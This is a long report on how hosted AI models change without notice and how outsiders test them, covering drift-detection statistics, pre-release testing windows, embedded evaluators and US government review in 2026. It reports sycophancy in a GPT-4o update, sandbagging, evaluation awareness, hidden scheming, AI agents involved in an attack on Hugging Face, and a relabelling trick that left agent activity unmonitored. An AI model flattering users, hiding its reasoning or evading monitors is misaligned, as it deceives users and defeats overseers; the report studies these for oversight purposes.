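Google's launch post for Gemini Pro 05-06 stated that the old name, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version", according to a user who quoted it in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). But Google gave no advance notice, and developers who missed the post had to spot the new version number in the technical data returned with each answer. One of them wrote on the forum that he had spent hours looking for a mistake in his own code.

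Google's critics accepted that a preview may change or disappear, but argued that a date in a model's name identifies a fixed copy, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked Google either to restore the March version or to promise that it would redirect only names containing "latest" to a different model. Others replied that Google's documentation had warned against relying on previews. That warning applies more clearly to withdrawing a model than to substituting another under the same name. If Google had disabled the old name, programs would have failed with an error message and their owners would have known at once, which one developer on the forum said he would have preferred.

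The substitution also affected published tests. According to the complaint, the cost of running the March version on Aider, a public coding benchmark, had been miscalculated and could not be measured again. According to another forum post, the March version had scored 90 per cent at 120,000 tokens on a test of long-text comprehension, but the model served under its old preview name now scored almost the same as the May version. Google reported that the May version scored higher than the March version on one coding test (75.6 per cent against 70.4) but lower on a mathematics test (83.0 against 86.7). Google had also repeated only part of its safety testing on the May version, to which it moved these users.

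One user found the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. He fixed the random seed, set the randomness of the answers to zero, and compared the text, token counts and probabilities he got under the two model names. On Vertex AI the results differed completely, so the name 03-25 referred to one model there and to another on Google's ordinary service for developers. He did not publish his data, but others could repeat the test.

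Google replied formally after eight days, according to the thread's updated title. A user who had tried the next version wrote that the company still had not explained what its model names meant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users normally choose a model by an undated name, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this can be a safety problem, including for users' mental health. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

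The same account describes how OpenAI checks an update. The company runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, and experienced staff talk to the model. Safety tests can block a launch. Finally, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. In April the automated results looked good and the trial users liked the update. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

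The trial was a poor test for flattery. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial also used such ratings to judge the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in it.

Another reason the safety tests missed the problem is that those that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but this update put ordinary users asking for advice at risk.

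OpenAI did not actively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes included too little information. It describes its safety testing in a system card only for big launches. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so at least six versions had used the name in under a year. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to list their known limitations, and to treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The public can't tell from the announcements whether OpenAI has left any changes out.

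### Faults that degraded Claude

In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to bugs in its serving system:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
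- From 25 August, a wrong setting made several models occasionally produce tokens that did not belong, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code.
- In the same week, new code exposed an older bug that could remove the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

During the routing fault, about 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages tended to go to the same server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Two researchers who tested Sonnet 4 on 31 August through different platforms could have reached different conclusions without either making a mistake.

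Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error and the results varied too much from run to run. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. The first bug had appeared 38 days earlier. A duty to announce changes would not have shortened that period much, since Anthropic did not know that the answers had changed.

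Anthropic added that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot inspect the servers to check this, but they can compare a model's answers at busy and quiet hours.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Before these incidents, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-4, on several benchmarks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Gao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can drift without notice, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared explicitly different versions. It is therefore better evidence of differences in behavior between versions than of secret changes by OpenAI.

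A well-known objection to the study is that a model can answer differently without having lost any ability. The Gemini redirect is an example. One developer complained that the May version's longer reasoning used up the space his program allowed for an answer. Another user posted data showing a response that stopped after exactly 8,192 tokens, which he identified as the output limit. A benchmark with the same limit would have counted this response as a failure, even if the model could have finished the task with a higher one.

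A change in a model's behaviour doesn't prove that the model has become less capable. But this distinction doesn't help a business whose tested procedure has stopped working, and it matters less for safety, because whether a model agrees to help with a cyberattack is a question of behaviour. If an update makes the model more willing to help, the earlier safety results are out of date, even if its abilities haven't changed.

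### How many questions a comparison needs

Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect. Suppose that a model could answer 84 per cent of a large pool of questions correctly in March and can answer 80 per cent now. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop (called the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the tester draws separate random questions for each version, the number of questions needed per version is:

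n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.84 − 0.80)² ≈ 1,440

In the first bracket, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. (The March accuracy is also 0.84, but only by coincidence.) The second bracket measures how much scores vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the drop. Detecting a drop half as large would take roughly four times as many questions.

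With 100 questions per version, the tester could reliably detect only falls of about 17 points or more. The tester usually needs fewer questions if both versions get the same ones. But anyone who repeats the test daily at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

### Model equality testing

Accuracy also ignores most of what an answer contains. Two models may both get 80 per cent of questions right and still differ in wording, tone and the mistakes they make. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the answers themselves. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy of the model and to the service under test, then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

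MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two of the reference model's answers to a prompt, and q and q′ are two of the service's answers to it. E is the average over many such pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the service runs the same model, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 16, and an answer from each matches at 10. The distance is then 12 + 16 − (2 × 10) = 8. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the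 models differ.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, or 250 answers from each side of the comparison. With that many answers, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent for detecting compressed models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written).

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests run in the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a particular model, for four Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run authentic copies for comparison. Eleven endpoints, or 35 per cent, produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights at both of the usual levels of precision. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Perplexity failed every test, and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses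 that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. The statistical test is also less dependable than the median suggests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect compression in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, its false-alarm rate. The same paper found large distances between copies of one model that ran on different serving software.

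Testers have no authentic copy of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can show that the model has changed since the first sample, but not that the first sample came from the model the developer had tested.

### More sensitive tests

A dishonest provider could recognise a test and send the tester's requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to make this harder by avoiding conspicuous patterns of requests. For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from an authentic copy of the model (*DiFR*, 2025), then works out where the service's answer would rank among the authentic ones. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. This method also requires the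 weights.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues avoid that requirement by tracking a service over time. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

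A study that monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a company hosting the model will leave them unchanged. The study found no change at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is reassuring for researchers who use its dated versions, but this result does not cover the models inside ChatGPT. The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer.

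Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them. The method uses prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even with randomness turned off, tiny differences in calculation make the model alternate between the two. After a small change to the model, it usually produces the same one every time. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78 per cent of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

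In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Google had done something similar with 03-25, but here the researchers could check the change they detected against a dated public record. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test of this kind for relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models.

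Providers can unintentionally make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output. This ruled out one-token checks through OpenRouter, but not on OpenAI's own service.

None of these tests can distinguish a harmless software upgrade from an update that has weakened a model's refusals. A safety reviewer who gets an alarm therefore has to rerun the original safety tests, which cost far more than 14 cents.

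## How long outside testers get before release

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer decides how long they get. For many leading models of 2025 and 2026, they got about a week. Once a hosted model is on sale, anyone who pays for it can check it for changes.

Few organisations are qualified to do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio, another non-profit, assesses biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models for their governments.

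### The work inside a testing window

A tester has several jobs to get through before the launch:

1. Set up access. The developer opens accounts, and the tester connects its own software to the model. Ideally the tester also gets a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.
2. Adapt the tests. Those written for older models may be too easy, or may not suit the way the new model uses tools.
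3. Draw out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. They try different prompts and build scaffolding so that the model can carry out long tasks.
4. Run the tests, usually several times, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
5. Check the failures. A task may be beyond the model, but a tool may also have broken, or the model may have refused or deliberately underperformed (called sandbagging).
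6. Report to the developer, which may dispute the findings or fix the problem.
7. Agree the published text with the developer, which may want confidential details removed.

Outside testers who get three weeks or less with a model usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolding or rerun tests that went wrong, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They fall back on public benchmarks and familiar prompts, and often find only obvious weaknesses.

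A short window therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. A tester who hasn't found the right prompt records that the attack failed, though a patient attacker might later succeed. Testers also sometimes overestimate danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time helps testers correct these overestimates, which gives developers their own reason to allow it.

More computing power can replace only some of the missing time. If a tester runs a scenario 100 times and the model never misbehaves, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs). After 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, and a tester with enough computers can run them all in parallel. But people still have to write a realistic scenario, read a good sample of the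 transcripts and work out why the model behaved as it did.

### Documented windows

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Some figures could therefore be wrong, but most entries quote the system card or tester's report they come from. The last column of the table converts calendar time to working days, counting five per week.

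| Model | Launch | Tester | Documented time | Working days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 |
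| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before launch | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
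| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | 6 |

Eight of the eleven testing windows lasted about six working days or less. The list includes only disclosed durations, so it may not represent the whole industry. Some launches had outside testing of unknown length. METR, for example, lists evaluations before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but gives no durations.

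The figures also measure different things. A tester that gets access seven days before a launch may have fewer than seven days to test, since it also has to set up and report. CAISI said its one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked at "fairly short notice".

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, states that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

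The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 per cent of the 20-working-day benchmark. Only GPT-5 came close to the benchmark. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI launched it on 7 August. However, METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, the seventeenth working day, and may not have kept its access until the launch.

The benchmark is a reasonable minimum for a new flagship model, but it would be excessive for a small update to a well-studied one.

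### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo did not provide a formal assessment. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, this was because Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo has also indicated that it had less testing time than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch.

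Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, probably added to the difficulty. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among the main reasons that examining a final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough. A model that notices a test may behave well only during that test. Testers therefore have to build scenarios that the model mistakes for real work, or look for signs of awareness in its internal calculations, and neither is easy to do in a few days.

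Readers learned more from Apollo's decision than they would have from a short favourable report, which many people would have taken to mean that the model was safe. The system card records that one specialist tester could not reach a conclusion, and Anthropic launched the model despite this.

A more detailed outside review came after customers had started using Opus 4.6. On 11 February Anthropic completed a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work of people who rely on it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy and other material, and published its opinion on 12 March, five weeks after the launch. By then Anthropic had given METR a revised version of the report, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match. METR could therefore influence Anthropic's account of the risk, but its review came too late to inform the decision to launch.

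### The cost of a longer window

Twenty working days is four weeks, a long wait compared with the six weeks before Google replaced the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the testers and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks and add that a developer may change a model so much in those 20 days that the testers' results no longer apply to the version it releases.

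Starting outside testing earlier avoids delaying the launch, but it gives the developer more time to change the model afterwards, so the results may not apply to the released version. If the developer freezes the model before testing, the results will apply, but the launch has to wait for the tests.

Testers can reduce the conflict by adapting their tests, building scaffolding and searching for good prompts on an early checkpoint, then rerunning the finished tests on the final one. The preparation takes weeks and the rerun perhaps a few days. This works only if the two versions are similar enough for the same prompts to succeed on both, and if the developer tells the testers what it has changed. Developers have already given SecureBio and Apollo two checkpoints each of a model, but Apollo's were only two days apart, which left no time for long preparation on the first.

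Deeper access can also make up for some of the time lost to a short testing period. Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it would give each one. But extra information is less useful when the period is very short, because testers have little time to read it.

### Restricted previews as testing windows

In a restricted preview, the developer has largely finished the model and earns money from some customers before public release. Outside testers could test the model during those weeks, with less risk that it will change while they work and less commercial pressure to hurry.

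If used for outside testing, the 2026 previews would have allowed different amounts of time. Selected defenders had Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days each. That included nine working days, less than half the European benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's restricted stage was meant to last only days. Claude Mythos Preview's partners had had access for nine weeks when Anthropic published the system card for its successors. Nine weeks would have been ample time for testing, but the Fable model that Anthropic then offered to the public was one of those successors, so some tests would have needed repeating.

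Developers would also have to give preview access to people whose job is to test the model for flaws. Google's Fairwind terms limit partners to defensive security work and research, so someone testing the model for biosecurity risks or deception would need a separate agreement. These testers would need access to the model both with and without its safeguards.

The developer would also have to let the results affect the release date. If it has decided to release the model widely on the thirteenth day, a serious finding on the twelfth would be hard to act on. Testers would also need permission to publish before the wider release, so that new customers could read their findings first.

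Even under these conditions, a preview starts too late to protect the first partners, because they use the model while it is still being tested. A preview therefore works better as an extension of earlier testing than as a replacement for it.

### Depth of access

Two testers with the same number of days can learn very different amounts, depending on which parts of the model they can reach. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

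| Access | What the tester can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with filters switched off | Dangerous abilities that appear in the answers; it is unreliable for finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers |
| Grey-box | Also see probabilities and some internal signals, and fine-tune the model on the tester's own data | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and some hidden behaviour |
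| White-box | Also examine and alter all internal calculations, and train the model towards a goal the tester sets | Harmful abilities that prompting misses entirely |

In January 2026, they knew of no case in which outsiders had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Deeper access makes it easier for a tester, or someone who hacks the tester's computers, to work out how the model is built. Developers can limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or inviting testers to their offices.

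Testers also need information they cannot get from the model, such as which dangerous subjects its training data included and what the developer's own tests found. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance is useful, but METR had to trust that it was accurate.

The paper defines three levels that combine access, information and time. Even the lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, requires at least 20 business days, so most of the documented windows would be too short to meet it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide the middle level, which includes fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of internal tests, at little extra security risk.

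Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go beyond testing models. They want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims against confidential evidence, including staff interviews, records of decisions and the way the company uses AI internally. They set out four "AI Assurance Levels":

- At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system.
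- At the second, they see more confidential material and judge the company as a whole. This is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels show how far a favourable report depends on the developer's honesty, which the length of a testing window does not. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them. That is a reason to examine their detailed requirements critically, but it doesn't weaken the basic point that outsiders cannot verify a claim without seeing the evidence for it.

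### The right to publish

Developers usually grant access to confidential material through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A reader of a favourable report then can't tell whether the assessor found nothing wrong or had to leave something out.

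Some secrecy is legitimate, because a full description of a successful jailbreak would help attackers and a training method may be very valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. This works if the tester decides the conclusions and the company can remove only narrow categories of detail.

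Testers can also show readers how much of their review rests on confidential evidence. In an updated review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR says it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark each conclusion that draws on such material, so that readers know where they have to trust METR.

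### Assessments inside the company

Outside testing normally starts when the developer is already preparing a launch, but some dangers arise well before then. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing. Tests of the released model may also miss changes that happened earlier in training. During one stretch of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Signs of scheming can also grow during training and then disappear from a model's visible reasoning, even if the tendency remains.

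Charnock, Williams and colleagues make both points in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) and recommend placing independent evaluators inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee and may examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. They usually work in the developer's offices.

METR carried out the first one at Anthropic and published the results in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents for bad behaviour. The employee found that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from the coding agent Claude Code. Changing one software setting altered the label, so the agent's activity went unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing through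 a chat window would not have found it, because the fault was in Anthropic's systems, not in the model.

The second was an investigation after the fact, in which METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. They planned two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to further visits. They could not question the model involved or directly access some of the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

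METR has also assessed several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored those models. METR combined this information with its own tests and published the report in May. These projects fill part of a gap in METR's record of testing before launches. Its *Featured Research* shows no evaluation of an individual model in partnership with the model's developer between November 2025 and June 2026.

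Embedded evaluators learn many secrets, and long contact with a company's staff may make them less critical of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervised access, waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor, and checks of their findings by colleagues who work elsewhere. They note that American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and permanent staff at the largest banks. Unlike these regulators, who have legal authority, evaluators can work inside an AI company only if it invites them.

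Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a route for unresolved concerns to reach the company's board. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### What became of the September promises

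On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside review team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI, which he heads, would do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

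Anthropic took about a month to get outside evaluators started. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six members, with offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when a question depends on them, according to the same article.

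Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted contents. This gives METR more freedom to publish than earlier reports had suggested. Reuters had reported days before that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. The published terms mainly cover access and publication, so METR's influence on a launch will probably depend on how Anthropic and the public react to its findings.

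Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which has the third of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio is in the first tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Readers told that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

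The evaluators are also funded differently. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, although it has accepted free access and usage credits for its research. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, a specialist AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though it conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A firm that could lose a large contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even without being asked.

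Anthropic has thus kept the main part of its promise, at least on access. There is less evidence about results. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it lists them as external reviews, not as work by the embedded team. If METR reports every three months, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, the embedded team's first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

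OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The exercise resembled METR's pilot at Anthropic in March, which was also a limited project with no lasting presence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments.

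In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz read this omission as a possible retreat, though he hoped the programme would be a step towards full access. At the end of November, METR had employee-like access at Anthropic, while OpenAI had begun a more limited programme with four capable assessors.

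## Government review before release

METR and the other embedded assessors work inside AI companies by invitation. A government has more ways to get access, since it can pass laws, restrict exports and choose its suppliers. In 2026 the US government mostly asked developers to submit their models for review voluntarily, but in June it also ordered one company to cut off users.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

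The plan for government access changed several times in the spring. In early May some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Others had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. (The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.) A May draft would have given agencies up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). President Trump pulled an earlier version of the executive order amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

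The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30 days. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model" | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer mentions it |
| Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Nothing; the process is secret |
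| The developer gives agencies access for up to 30 days | The developer, which may decline | Whatever the developer or the government announces |
| "Trusted partners" receive the model early | The developer and the government together | The partners' names, if anyone publishes them |

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Going by its wording, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people grow dangerous viruses.

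The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to its trusted partners, not to the public. A restricted preview like Claude Mythos Preview's would therefore come after the government's review. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so a full window would just meet the European benchmark for outside testing. But the order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. This does not remove powers that officials have under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves every department's legal authority. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision about its model could not rely on the order to challenge it.

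Because the process is voluntary, it can miss models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

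### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The disclaimer's limits became clear ten days later, on 12 June, when the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had introduced that week. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

The department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to suspend worldwide access, according to a records request by Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that later sued for documents about the government's review of AI models. An order to restrict access by nationality may have the same effect in practice, because a company that cannot check every user's nationality within ninety minutes has to shut out all of them.

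The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Protect Democracy called this use of export controls novel and cited "A Kill Switch for Frontier AI", an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

The government's concern seems to have been hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes the case as the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". A newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), published four days after the order, includes the argument that the vulnerabilities at issue were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If that is right, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, and it took Mythos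 5 away from the vetted defenders it was meant for. The government may have had evidence of a greater danger that it could not share, but outsiders had no way to tell.

Commerce at first restored only partial access to Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy. By July the UK AI Security Institute was testing the model, so at least some foreign nationals could use it again. By autumn Anthropic was offering newer versions of both Fable and Mythos.

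Anthropic could obey the order so quickly because it hosts the models itself. If it had published the weights, no order could have recalled the copies. The order used the strongest power the government exercised in 2026, and that power applied after release, so a developer could complete the voluntary review, launch its model and still have to withdraw it.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 and published a preview system card. It restricted access at the government's request but objected to the process becoming the default for new models. It released the models widely on 9 July.

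This was a good result for public documentation because people could read the preview card 13 days before most of them could use the models. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after that model's launch. Other developers could also publish a card before wide release, without any government request.

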